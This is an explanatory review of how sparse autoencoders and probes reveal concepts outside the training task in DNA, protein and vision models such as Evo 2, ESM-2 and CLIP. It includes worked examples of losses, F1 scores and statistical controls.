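# Concepts beyond the training task in scientific and vision models

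## Narrowly trained models and how their internal features are found

Evo 2 is a neural network trained to read a stretch of DNA and predict the next letter. Its developers, led by the nonprofit Arc Institute, did not train it to identify the organism. In *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2*, Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, examined the numbers that Evo 2 computes on random stretches of bacterial genomes. Those numbers carry information about which species the DNA came from and how closely that species is related to others.

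Evo 2 was trained narrowly, meaning on one kind of data with one objective. The objective is the quantity that training improves, which for Evo 2 is how accurately it predicts the next letter in a sequence. Training can also lead a model to learn information that isn't part of the objective but helps meet it. Evo 2 reads long sequences, for example, so identifying the species from the early part of a sequence could improve its predictions for the rest. Researchers have reported comparable findings in models of proteins, tissue slides and photographs. The strength of each finding depends on how they examined the model's internals and how they chose the label.

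### The models and their training

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, one for each position, or residue. Hunklinger and Ferruz (2025), in *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models for Sequence Design*, define a protein language model as a neural network trained to estimate how probable such a string is. Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026), in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, describe how ESM-2, the most studied of these models, was trained. About 15% of the residues in each protein were hidden at random, and the model learned to predict them from the residues that remained on either side. It was trained only on sequences, without structures or descriptions of function. The smallest of its several versions has 8 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) in six layers,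 and a version common in research has 650 million in 33 layers.

ESMC is a newer protein language model with the same fill-in-the-blank objective. Biohub, a biomedical research organisation, released it in May 2026 after training it on about 2.8 billion sequences. The largest version has 6 billion parameters and 80 layers, according to the model's documentation, *ESMC* (Biohub, 2026). Much of the training data is metagenomic, meaning it comes from DNA gathered in bulk from places such as soil, often from organisms that nobody has grown or described. Metagenomic sequences made up 64% of the data for the first million training steps and 37.5% for the remaining 500,000.

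Unlike both, Evo 2 reads in one direction and predicts what comes next. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained a version with 7 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion DNA letters and another with 40 billion parameters on 9.3 trillion. The genomes came from bacteria, archaea, eukaryotes (the group that includes animals, plants and fungi) and the viruses that infect bacteria. Training began with windows of 8,192 letters, which were later extended to a million. As a safety measure, the developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, and Evo 2 predicts the DNA of those viruses poorly.

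Vision encoders turn images into vectors. CLIP, from OpenAI, learned from images and their captions, while DINOv2, from Meta, learned from images alone. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) compares the two because of this difference. A caption can name a country, an event or the words on a sign, so a concept inside CLIP may have come from language, a source DINOv2 lacked. Strictly speaking, CLIP's training is less narrow than that of the other models here.

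### Activations, embeddings and features

All of these models work in layers. At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers, called activations, for every position in the input (a residue, a DNA letter or a small square patch of an image). The smallest ESM-2 has 320 activations per residue at each layer. The running list that one layer passes to the next is called the residual stream, and most of the methods below read activations from it.

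An embedding is a vector of activations that represents a whole input, although papers on protein models also use the word for the vector at a single residue. A common way to make one for a protein is to average the activations over all its positions. Goodfire averaged Evo 2's activations over many stretches of a genome to get one vector per species. Averaging nearly erases a property that appears at only three of 400 residues, but preserves one that appears throughout the sequence.

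A single neuron, meaning one of the numbers in the list, tends to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers explain this with superposition, the idea that the model stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, which is a particular mixture of many neurons. Directions can overlap a little without much harm as long as only a few concepts are active at once. A feature is a direction in the activations that responds to one recognisable thing, and the practical problem is finding these directions.

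### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first, whose own parameters stay fixed. It rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In the version that Stevens and colleagues use, an encoder turns the activation vector $x$ into feature values $f$, and a decoder turns the feature values back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

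$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ are what training adjusts. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so a feature is either off or positive. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Training minimises the loss

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

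The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which discourages switching many features on, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

To illustrate the penalty's effect, suppose a model has only two neurons and its SAE has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Let the rows of the encoder equal these directions, with $b_{\text{dec}}$ zero and $b_{\text{enc}}$ = (−4, −4, 0). An input produces the activations $x$ = (3, 4).

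- The encoder multiplies $x$ by each direction and gets 3, 4 and 5.
- Adding the offsets gives −1, 0 and 5, and ReLU turns these into the feature values $f$ = (0, 0, 5).
- The decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), a perfect reconstruction.
- With $\lambda$ = 0.1 the loss is 0 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.5.

The feature values (3, 4, 0) would also reconstruct the input perfectly, but their penalty would be 0.1 × 7 = 0.7. Training therefore favours using one feature over using two. Real activations do not decompose into features this neatly, and some reconstruction error always remains.

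Another way to enforce sparsity is to keep only the $k$ largest feature values and set the rest to zero. The loss is then the reconstruction error alone. In the toy case with $k$ = 1 and no offsets, the encoder's outputs are 3, 4 and 5, only the 5 is kept, and the result is the same. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, chose this top-k design because it reconstructs better at a given level of sparsity and lets the researcher set the number of active features directly. They warn that it may worsen feature absorption, where a general feature fails to activate on some inputs because a more specific one activates in its place. For Evo 2, Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* describes a variant that applies the limit across a batch of inputs, so some positions can use more features than others. Goodfire had also trained ReLU versions, but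 switched to this variant because its loss was lower and its features looked equally clear.

The dictionary is usually much larger than the activation vector. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes ESMC's own SAE, which expands 2,560 activations at layer 60 into 16,384 features, with exactly $k = 64$ active at any residue. Researchers choose these numbers, and their choices affect which features they find. Adams and colleagues found that a smaller $k$ and a larger dictionary each yielded more features specific to one protein family. An SAE's list of features is therefore one possible breakdown of the activations, and the number of features of a given type depends as much on the settings as on the model.

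### Probes

A probe, an older and simpler tool, is a classifier or regression trained to predict a concept from a model's activations. The researcher picks the concept and collects inputs with known labels to train the probe. A linear probe computes $\hat{y} = w \cdot x + b$, where $x$ is the vector of activations and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. If the probe predicts well on inputs it did not train on, the activations contain the information in an accessible form.

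A probe can find only concepts that researchers have labeled in advance. An SAE trains without labels and returns thousands of numbered features, some of them unexpected, which researchers must then name. Probes are better for answering a specific question. For example, Goodfire chose which layer of Evo 2 to use in its work on ancestry by checking where probes for taxonomic groups performed best.

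Researchers also train probes on SAE features. Adams and colleagues trained them to predict four properties of proteins: local folding, location in the cell, stability under heat, and whether hamster cells can produce the protein. These probes performed about as well as probes on the raw activations, and had the advantage that a large weight points to a feature researchers can inspect. For most of these tasks, the team tested the probes on proteins with limited similarity to the training proteins, because a probe can otherwise succeed by matching near-copies.

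A probe's accuracy also needs to be compared with a baseline. Hu and colleagues trained a linear probe to classify enzymes into 161 types based on which features of ESMC's SAE were most active on each protein. The probe was right 78.9% of the time, although ESMC itself was never trained on enzyme types. But a probe given only the three-letter fragments present in each sequence reached 57.3%, and BLASTp, the standard program for finding similar sequences, reached 80.5%. Conventional methods could thus get most of the same information directly from the sequences. Adding the strengths of the features raised the accuracy of the ESMC probe to 85.6%.

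### How a feature gets its name

The most direct way to name a feature is to look at the inputs that activate it most. For image models, Stevens and colleagues retrieve the patches with the highest activations, and a person can quickly see what they share, such as teeth. Protein sequences are harder to read by eye, so Adams and colleagues built InterProt, a viewer that aligns the top sequences for a feature and colours the protein's three-dimensional structure by activation strength. They used it to identify features for helices, short conserved patterns and whole functional units (domains). Some features were very specific, active only at the start of a helix, for example, or only where the helix is buried inside the protein.

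Nobody can inspect tens of thousands of features by hand, so language models now name many of them. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a set of proteins that activated a feature to different degrees, along with database information about each protein, and asked it to describe the feature. Claude then used the description to predict how strongly other proteins would activate the feature. Across 1,200 features, the median correlation between predicted and measured activation was 0.72. However, this test works at the level of whole proteins, so a description can pass it while missing which residues matter. For ESMC, GPT-5 agents described all 16,384 features.

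The more rigorous method is to compare a feature with existing annotations. Databases such as Swiss-Prot, a curated catalogue of proteins, record which residues belong to a binding site, a helix or a domain. Suppose a feature fires on 200 residues, meaning its value exceeds a chosen threshold on each of them. The database marks 300 residues as part of one type of binding site, and 150 of these are among the feature's 200.

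- Precision is the share of the feature's residues that carry the annotation: 150 / 200 = 0.75.
- Recall is the share of annotated residues on which the feature fires: 150 / 300 = 0.5.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.75 / 1.25 = 0.6.

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. A feature that fires everywhere has perfect recall, but its precision is poor for any rare concept, so its F1 is low.

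Studies calculate F1 in different ways, so their scores are not comparable. Simon and Zou noticed that recall counted by residue is low for very precise features. One of their features fires on only two positions in tyrosine recombinase domains, which are hundreds of residues long. It had perfect precision but a recall of 0.011. They therefore calculate recall by domain, counting a domain as found if the feature fires correctly anywhere inside it, which raises this feature's recall to 1.0. If the 300 residues in the example above formed ten domains and the feature fired in nine of them, recall would be 0.9 and F1 would be about 0.82 instead of 0.6. Adams and colleagues instead measure whether a feature's activation predicts that a protein belongs to a given family, and they call a feature family-specific if F1 exceeds 0.7. The F1 expected by chance also varies. When Setlur and colleagues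 shuffled the labels, whole-protein annotations still had a median F1 of about 0.5.

### The first studies of protein models

InterPLM and InterProt, which appeared within months of each other, were the first to apply SAEs to protein language models. In InterPLM, Simon and Zou used the smallest ESM-2 model and expanded the 320 neurons in each layer into 10,240 features. They compared both neurons and features with 433 Swiss-Prot concepts. A match counted only if its F1 score exceeded 0.5 on one set of 25,000 proteins and again on a second, held-out set, because the best of millions of feature-concept pairs will score well by chance. Up to 46 neurons per layer passed, covering 15 concepts, compared with up to 2,548 SAE features covering 143 concepts.

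Comparing 46 neurons with 2,548 features somewhat exaggerates the difference, since there are 32 times as many features as neurons. The proportions are about 14% and 25%. The rise from 15 concepts to 143 is better evidence that ESM-2 stores concepts as directions across many neurons. Simon and Zou also ran a control in which they shuffled the model's parameters, destroying whatever it had learned, and trained new SAEs on the result. No features for biological concepts appeared, but hundreds still matched individual amino acids. An SAE can therefore pick up regularities that are already in the input, so a feature for something as obvious as an amino acid shows little about what the model learned in training.

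Adams and colleagues used the larger ESM-2 with 650 million parameters. They mainly found that many features each respond to a single protein family. One fires strongly on the central helix of beta-lactamases, enzymes that break down antibiotics such as penicillin, and only weakly on similar helices elsewhere. Such features were most common in the early and middle layers. ESM-2 was not given family labels, but knowing the family makes a hidden amino acid much easier to guess, and they suggest that the model relies on this to do its task. Later work applied the method to larger models. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used it on the version of ESM-2 with 3 billion parameters, which underlies the structure predictor ESMFold. Goodfire's SAE on Evo 2 produced features for genes, RNA molecules and the helices of the proteins that the DNA encodes.

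Annotations are an imperfect standard. Swiss-Prot concepts account for fewer than 20% of the InterPLM features across layers, and the rest may be unknown biology, mixtures or noise. Some apparent errors are gaps in the database. One InterPLM feature that fires on a short pattern called the Nudix box was highly active on a protein that lacked the label in Swiss-Prot, but a second database, InterPro, lists the pattern there. A feature can also be less reliable than its label suggests. Evo 2 has a feature labelled as marking prophages, which are viral DNA inserted in bacterial genomes, but the benchmark study *LAMBDA* found that it fires cleanly on prophages in some genomes and noisily or in the wrong places in others.

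## When a concept counts as outside the training task

Training can be narrow in three ways, and a concept may fall outside the task in one way but not another. The objective is narrow if training improves only one quantity. The labels are narrow if the answers supplied during training, such as species names, cover only one type of fact. The data are narrow if the examples come from a small part of the world.

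### Objective, labels and data

Evo 2 is trained only to predict the next DNA letter, but its data is very broad. The collection that Brixi and colleagues assembled for it holds 8.84 trillion DNA letters, including 113,379 genomes of bacteria and archaea and 15,032 of eukaryotes. The data has no labels in the usual sense, because the next letter is the answer. However, in the later phase of training, the developers inserted text tags giving an organism's lineage from domain down to species. These tags appear every 131,000 letters in bacterial and archaeal genomes and at the start of many viral sequences. The loss excluded these tags, so Evo 2 was never trained to predict a species name, though training did reward it for using the name to predict the DNA that followed.

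*GENERator* (2025) describes a DNA model with a similar objective but narrower data. It was trained only on eukaryotic DNA, about 386 billion letters according to *Evaluating DNA function understanding in genomic language models using evolutionarily implausible sequences* (2025). Such a model could learn to encode the difference between plants and fungi, but encoding the difference between eukaryotes and bacteria does not help it in training, because its data contains no bacterial DNA. Encoding species would not help a model trained on a single genome.

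Experiments on images support the same conclusion. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025), Fan, Tong and colleagues kept DINOv2's objective and changed the data. They trained some encoders on ImageNet-1k, a standard set of object photographs, and others on 2 billion images from the web. They then connected each encoder to a language model and asked it questions about pictures. The ImageNet encoders did worse on every measure, and unlike the web encoders, they did not improve as they grew from 1 billion to 3 billion parameters. ImageNet is much smaller and less varied than the web data, so this comparison cannot separate the effects of size and variety. In a second experiment, every model was shown 2 billion images and only the selection differed. Selecting images that contained writing improved the answers about text and charts.

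Labels can carry information about concepts they don't name. In *BIOCLIP 2*, Gu, Stevens and colleagues (2025) trained a vision encoder to match photographs of organisms to their names. The labels cover 952,257 taxonomic groups and don't mention habitat, behaviour or sex. But a full label lists seven ranks, from kingdom to species, and related species often live in similar places, so the labels carry some information about habitat. In a smaller experiment, the score on a test about fish habitats fell by 1.3% when the team trained on scientific names alone.

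### Four kinds of non-target concept

A non-target concept is something a model encodes that neither its objective nor its labels name. There are four main kinds:

- A hidden cause is a property of the input's source that helps the model meet its objective. For a model that predicts DNA, species identity is a hidden cause.
- A tolerated by-product neither helps nor hurts. An animal's sex is an example in a species classifier, since the correct answer is the same for males and females.
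- A dataset artifact comes from how people collected or selected the data. The scanner that produced the image of a tissue slide is an example.
- An out-of-domain concept is not about the model's subject matter at all, such as written words in an object recogniser.

It may seem odd that a species classifier would keep information about sex, since its training pulls all images of a species towards the same name. Gu and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. The loss compares an image's embedding $x$ with a vector $\mu_k$ for each species $k$ by taking the dot product $\mu_k \cdot x$. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the embeddings of males and females. If $\delta$ is perpendicular to every species vector, then

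$$\mu_k \cdot (x + \delta) = \mu_k \cdot x \quad \text{for every } k$$

and the comparison comes out the same for both sexes. The team proves a related result for species whose vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another. This explains why the loss permits such information, but not why a model would have it in the first place.

Some concepts outside the training task can be read from a network before it is trained. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) made images in which shape, texture and colour varied independently, and trained classifiers to recognise one of the three. They then trained probes for all three properties on these classifiers and on untrained networks. Probes on the untrained networks scored well above chance. In related images, each showing a large letter built from copies of a small one, probes on one untrained network could identify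 either letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% by chance. Training made the target property easier to read and the others harder, though probes for the others still did better than chance.

A probe that finds sex in a species classifier shows little about training unless someone also runs it on an untrained network. But in BioCLIP 2, the sexes became easier to tell apart as the training data grew, which information carried over from the input cannot explain.

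The four kinds overlap because they describe different things about a concept. "Hidden cause" and "tolerated by-product" describe its effect on the training score, "dataset artifact" describes its origin, and "out-of-domain" describes its subject. The hospital that prepared a tissue slide is both a dataset artifact and out-of-domain. If the model is trained to fill in missing parts of the slide, the hospital is also a hidden cause, because its staining affects the missing colours.

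Written words can help a model in the same way. A species classifier could correctly classify a photograph of a museum label just by reading the name. Gu and colleagues removed museum images that showed no organism, including pictures of labels, but labels photographed beside a specimen could remain after such filtering.

Which kind a concept belongs to also depends on the training objective. A bird's sex is a by-product in a species classifier, but it would be a hidden cause for a model that fills in missing patches of the same photographs, because males and females often differ in plumage.

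### Why a predictor should learn hidden causes

The usual training score for a model such as Evo 2 is cross-entropy, the average of $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the letter that came next. It is measured in bits, and lower is better. A model that gives each of the four DNA letters a probability of 25% scores 2 bits per letter.

Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, analyse how low this score can go at each position in a sequence. If the statistics of the data do not drift, the lowest possible score never rises as the model sees more context. It falls if, for example, each sequence comes from one of several coins with different biases, because the earlier tosses indicate which coin it is, and a model that minimises its loss has to use them. With a single biased coin, it stays the same because earlier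 tosses don't help predict the next one. They trained small transformers on several kinds of synthetic sequence, and the models' scores converged to the predicted curves.

The same reasoning applies to species. Suppose half the training sequences come from a species whose DNA is 70% G or C, and half from a species whose DNA is 30% G or C. Within each species, G and C are equally common, A and T are equally common, and the letters are otherwise independent.

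A predictor that ignores species sees each letter 25% of the time overall, so it can do no better than 2 bits per letter. A predictor that knows the species scores

$$-(0.7 \log_2 0.35 + 0.3 \log_2 0.15) \approx 1.881 \text{ bits per letter}$$

for either species, a saving of about 0.119 bits.

A third predictor has to infer the species from context, starting at even odds. Each G or C multiplies the odds in favour of the first species by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and each A or T divides them by the same amount. After ten letters, seven of them G or C, the odds are $(7/3)^4$, or about 30 to 1. The predictor then gives a 68.7% probability that the next letter is G or C, close to the 70% it would give if it knew the species.

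Having to infer the source adds very little loss. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) gives the standard bound that, over the whole sequence, such a predictor loses at most $\log_2(1/w)$ bits more than one given the true source, where $w$ is the predictor's initial probability for that source. Here $w$ is 1/2, so the extra loss is at most 1 bit in total, however long the sequence.

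| Letters | Ignoring species (bits) | Knowing species (bits) | Inferring species (bits, at most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 18.8 | 19.8 |
| 100 | 200 | 188.1 | 189.1 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,881.3 | 1,882.3 |

The frequencies in this example are realistic. *Genomic Legacies of Ancient Adaptation Illuminate GC-Content Evolution in Bacteria* (Teng, Liao and colleagues, 2022) found that GC content, the share of G and C, ranges from about 16% to 77% across 11,083 bacterial genomes. Most genomes are either below 45% or above 60%. According to *The effect of the genomic GC content bias of prokaryotic organisms*, average GC content is 70.42% in the Actinobacteria and 29.69% in the Fusobacteria, two large groups of bacteria.

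Close relatives are harder to tell apart this way. More than 60% of the variation that Teng and colleagues measured lies between phyla, the broadest groups of bacteria, so species within a phylum tend to be more alike. If the two species in the example had GC contents of 52% and 48%, knowing which was which would save only about 0.0012 bits per letter, or one bit over roughly 870 letters. The benefit of encoding species therefore depends on how much the species in the data differ and on the model's context length.

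Brixi and colleagues tested whether Evo 2 can work out an organism's genetic code from the surrounding DNA. In most organisms, any of the three-letter sequences TAA, TAG and TGA marks the end of a protein. In ciliates, a group of single-celled organisms, only TGA does. The team inserted these stop signals into genes from five species and measured how much this lowered the probability Evo 2 gave each sequence. Evo 2 identified the ciliate code only when it had 4,000 to 8,000 letters of DNA around the inserted signal. This is good evidence that it infers something about the organism and uses it, although many species share the same code.

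Evo 2 can also adapt to patterns that have nothing to do with organisms. In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, Breslow, Mishra and Revsine (2025) gave it artificial reasoning tasks written in DNA letters. Its performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of examples in the input.

None of this guarantees that a model encodes species as such. In the two-species example, the ideal predictor needs only a running count of how many more letters have been G or C than A or T. As Riechers and colleagues point out, a predictor can treat two histories alike if they lead to the same predictions about the future, so it would not need separate representations for two species with identical statistics.

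A model may also rely on one clue over another that is just as useful. When Hermann and Lampinen made colour and shape equally predictive of the right answer, colour could be decoded almost perfectly from one classifier, while shape became harder to decode than from an untrained network. Their classifiers and images were much simpler than Evo 2 and its genomes, but a DNA model might rely on GC content in the same way and encode little else about species. A probe for species therefore needs to outperform one given only the GC content.

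### Hard cases

Protein structure is a non-target concept in ESM-2, but it is central to the model's subject. The training objective is narrow and there are no structural labels, though the data are narrow only in that they are all protein sequences. Structure is a hidden cause of those sequences. Amino acids that touch in the folded protein have to fit together, so one helps to predict the other. Gu and colleagues describe the emergence of structural information in such models as unexpected, but it would be more surprising if ESM-2 encoded nothing about structure. It is less clear how much of the structure these models capture. Goodfire, citing earlier work, notes that protein language models predict which amino acids interact from memorised local patterns, without fully representing the folded protein.

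A caption-trained encoder such as CLIP is narrow only in its objective, which is to match images with text. Captions can quote written words, so reading is partly a labelled skill. The Web-DINO family of encoders is a better test because Fan and colleagues trained it on images alone, without captions or other labels. Its objective is also narrow, but its data include a great deal of writing, which is arguably part of the domain for a model of general web images. Writing would clearly be outside the domain of a model trained only to name animals.

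Gu and colleagues built BioCLIP 2 by taking a CLIP model trained on captioned web images and training it further on 214 million images of organisms mixed with 26 million general image-caption pairs. The objective is narrow throughout, but only the organism images have narrow labels, and the data as a whole are not narrow. A concept in BioCLIP 2 could therefore come from the species labels, the organism images themselves or the general captions. Comparing BioCLIP 2 with the original CLIP shows what the later training changed, but researchers would have to train a model from scratch on only the organism images and species labels to find out what those can produce by themselves.

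## Readable, represented and used: three claims about a concept

When researchers write that a model encodes a concept, they may be making any of three claims:

- The concept is readable. A probe can predict it from the model's activations, on inputs that the probe did not train on.
- The concept is represented. The model has a feature or a geometry devoted to it. A feature should respond to the concept and to little else, while a geometry is an arrangement of embeddings that mirrors the concept, such as distances between species that follow their ancestry. The evidence has to show that the match is not due to chance, and ideally that the feature changes when only the concept changes.
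- The concept is used. The model's output depends on it. To show this, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes as expected.

### Why a readable concept may go unused

Gu and colleagues describe a geometry for BioCLIP 2 in which the difference $\delta$ between male and female embeddings has no effect on the species scores. A probe with its weights along $\delta$ can still separate the sexes, so sex is readable even though the species classifier does not use it.

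Huang and Chang found the same mismatch in a trained network (*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, 2025). They trained a vision transformer, the type of network behind CLIP and DINOv2, to count squares and rectangles in simple images, and it learned to do this perfectly. This type of network has a position for each image patch and an extra one, the CLS token, from which it produces its answer. Huang and Chang trained probes to predict the count from each kind of position. They also used activation patching, which means copying the activations at one position from a run on one image into a run on another and letting the network finish.

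In the final layers, probes on patches that contained an object gave the right count more than 90% of the time. But copying these activations from a two-object image into the model's run on a one-object image did not change its answer of one. Huang and Chang suggest that by this depth the network no longer moves information from the patches to the CLS token.

They also found the reverse in the middle layers. Probes on the object patches did poorly there, yet copying a single object's activations from one image to another changed the model's answer from one to two, even though both images had that object in the same place. A model can therefore use information that a linear probe barely detects, so a failed probe is weak evidence that a concept plays no role.

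*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) measures the gap between what a probe can read from a language model and what the model uses. It takes a probe that reads from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct whether a statement is true, and breaks the probe's direction down into SAE features. The features that mattered most to the probe overlapped by only about 12% with those that most affected the model's output. Ablating the features in both groups flipped the model's answer in up to 27% of cases. Ablating the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped the answer in 6% of cases, and ablating random features flipped it in 1%.

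*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, gives two reasons for such results. Later layers may never use the property the probe found. Or the probe may rely on something that merely correlates with the property, as a word's frequency correlates with its part of speech. A probe for species could likewise rely on GC content.

### Controls for a probe

One basic control is to train the same probe on raw statistics of the input, such as letter counts for DNA or average pixel colour for images. *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that a deterministic model's activations cannot contain information that the input lacks, since the model computes them from the input alone. If a probe on letter counts does equally well, the comparison gives no evidence that the model made the information easier to read. The evidence on Evo 2 includes such a check against nucleotide statistics.

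A raw baseline can also test what a probe relies on. In *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) trained probes to identify cell types from the representations of models whose input is the activity of each gene in a cell. They then traced each prediction back through the network to the genes that supported it. Known marker genes ranked much higher by this measure than by activity, so the probes were not simply following the most active genes. But one family of models receives the genes in order of activity, so a gene may seem important in those models partly because it comes early.

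The next control, used by Hermann and Lampinen, is a randomly initialised copy of the model. Its layers still mix and transform the input, and a linear probe can sometimes read a concept more easily from the result than from the input itself. To show that training made a concept readable, a probe on the trained model therefore has to beat both the raw statistics and a probe on the random copy.

Shuffling the labels tests the probe itself. A linear probe on 2,560 activations has 2,561 adjustable numbers, so it can nearly always split 1,000 proteins into any two groups, even random ones, which makes its accuracy on those proteins uninformative. On new proteins, a probe trained on shuffled labels should score at chance. If it does better, information has probably leaked from the training set into the test set. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a stricter version for language models. They gave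 each distinct word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so that a probe could succeed by memorising words. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on these random ones.

Even a probe that passes these tests may have learned to recognise groups of similar inputs. The remedy is to hold out whole groups for testing. In *RumiFold*, Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) trained probes on the activations of several protein models to find an enzyme's active site, the few residues that carry out the reaction. For ESM-2 with 650 million parameters, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect probe, fell from 0.873 to 0.154 when whole protein families were held out. The score for domain probes fell only from 0.613 to 0.513.

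The test sets may differ in other ways, so the drop is only a rough measure. Still, it suggests that the active-site probe succeeded mostly by recognising families in its training data. A habitat probe on BioCLIP 2 would need a similar test on genera the probe was not trained on.

### Chance matches between features and concepts

Naming SAE features raises a different problem, because researchers compare every feature with every concept. With 10,000 features and 500 concepts, for example, they compare 5 million pairs. If an unrelated pair has a one in a thousand chance of passing the threshold for a match, about 5,000 pairs will pass by chance.

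Counting the concepts that have at least one matching feature does not help. Each concept has 10,000 chances to find a match and on average finds ten. If the chances are independent, the probability that a concept finds none is

$$0.999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.000045$$

so a completely meaningless dictionary would probably appear to cover all 500 concepts.

One solution is to use a much stricter threshold for each pair. Keeping the probability of even one false match below 5% would require a threshold of 0.05 / 5,000,000, or one in 100 million. Another solution is to test the matches again on new data, as Simon and Zou did for InterPLM. If the second test is independent, only about five of the 5,000 chance matches will pass again. But if both datasets contain close relatives of the same proteins, the tests are not independent and many more can pass.

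A second test also cannot remove matches that are real but uninformative. A random direction in the activations may correlate with a protein family because the activations differ between families in many directions. Researchers can measure how often this happens by running the same labelling procedure on an untrained dictionary.

Lu and colleagues did so for RumiFold, a language model that they trained further to predict protein structures and answer questions about protein function. The model stores activations for each residue, called its memory, and accesses them when it answers. They trained SAEs with 16,384 features on this memory and compared the features with 562 concepts for residues and 8,714 for whole proteins, about 152 million pairs. They labeled a feature only if it predicted a concept on held-out proteins better than an untrained dictionary of the same size did. Under this rule,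 13.7% of the active features received a label, compared with 1.1% for the untrained dictionary.

Chance therefore explains only a small part of the labels. The comparison is weaker evidence of what training on structures added, because an SAE on the ESMC embeddings that RumiFold takes as input had an even larger share of labelled features, 21.3%. Most of these respond to protein families. But RumiFold's memory had more features for functional sites. Of 69 active-site concepts, 19 had their own feature there, compared with 7 in ESMC.

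An untrained dictionary is also a fairly easy baseline to beat. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used harder ones on two language models. They fixed either the encoder or the decoder of an SAE at random values, or kept the decoder's directions close to their random starting points, and trained the rest as usual. These SAEs scored 0.87 for how well a language model could explain their features and 0.69 for how well single features predicted a concept, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. High scores on such tests are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found directions the model uses.

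The team also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, most of them rare. Three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of these features, even though their reconstructions captured 71% of the variance. The fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common, which suggests that SAEs are likely to miss rare concepts.

### Testing vision features against human annotations

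Images allow a more direct test because people have labelled large collections of them and software can edit one detail at a time. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on CLIP and DINOv2 embeddings. They compared the SAE features with human annotations of birds (such as the colour and pattern of each body part) and of objects in everyday scenes. Since an SAE may split one attribute across several features, they allowed up to three features to represent it together.

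Larger dictionaries produced more chance matches, as expected from the arithmetic above, so Klotz and colleagues subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. Trained SAEs still did better than untrained ones, but remained well below probes trained directly on the embeddings. Much of what is readable in CLIP therefore did not appear as a feature or small group of features.

Klotz and colleagues then used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in a single attribute. In one pair, a bird's plain breast becomes spotted while its pose and the background stay the same. Let $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ be the average change in the features matched to the added attribute, counting them as 1 if any of them is active and 0 otherwise, and let $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ be the same for the removed attribute. The score is

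$$\Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

If the "spotted" features switch on and the "plain" features switch off in every pair, the score is 1 − (−1) = 2. If the edit does not affect the features, the score is 0. Untrained SAEs scored close to 0.

For top-k SAEs, the match with the bird annotations improved up to a dictionary size of 2,048, but the response to image edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. Many of the extra matching features apparently responded to something that tends to accompany the attribute. A response to an edit is good evidence that a feature represents the edited attribute, although an image generator may also alter details that nobody notices. It does not show that the model uses the feature, because the experiment changes only the image and does not measure the feature's effect on later processing.

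Automatic measures are a poor substitute for such tests. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) compares seven measures of vision SAEs across 27 combinations of SAE design, encoder and dataset. Most were at best moderately correlated with one another. One measure works like the naming test in InterPLM, but gives the language model captions of image patches instead of protein data. It passed a shuffling control, scoring 0.35 with the real captions and −0.01 with shuffled ones in one configuration. It also agreed fairly well with human participants (a correlation of 0.62), but this result is based on only 14 images and two features, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87.

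### Features that come and go

A feature may pass all of these tests and still fail to appear when someone trains the SAE again. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random initialization. They matched features between the two SAEs to make them as similar as possible overall, and counted a match as shared if its directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. Only 30% of features were shared between SAEs with 131,000 features trained on the language model Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% between SAEs with about 33,000 features trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M. Some of the unshared features had clear meanings, so a single SAE misses meaningful features that another would find.

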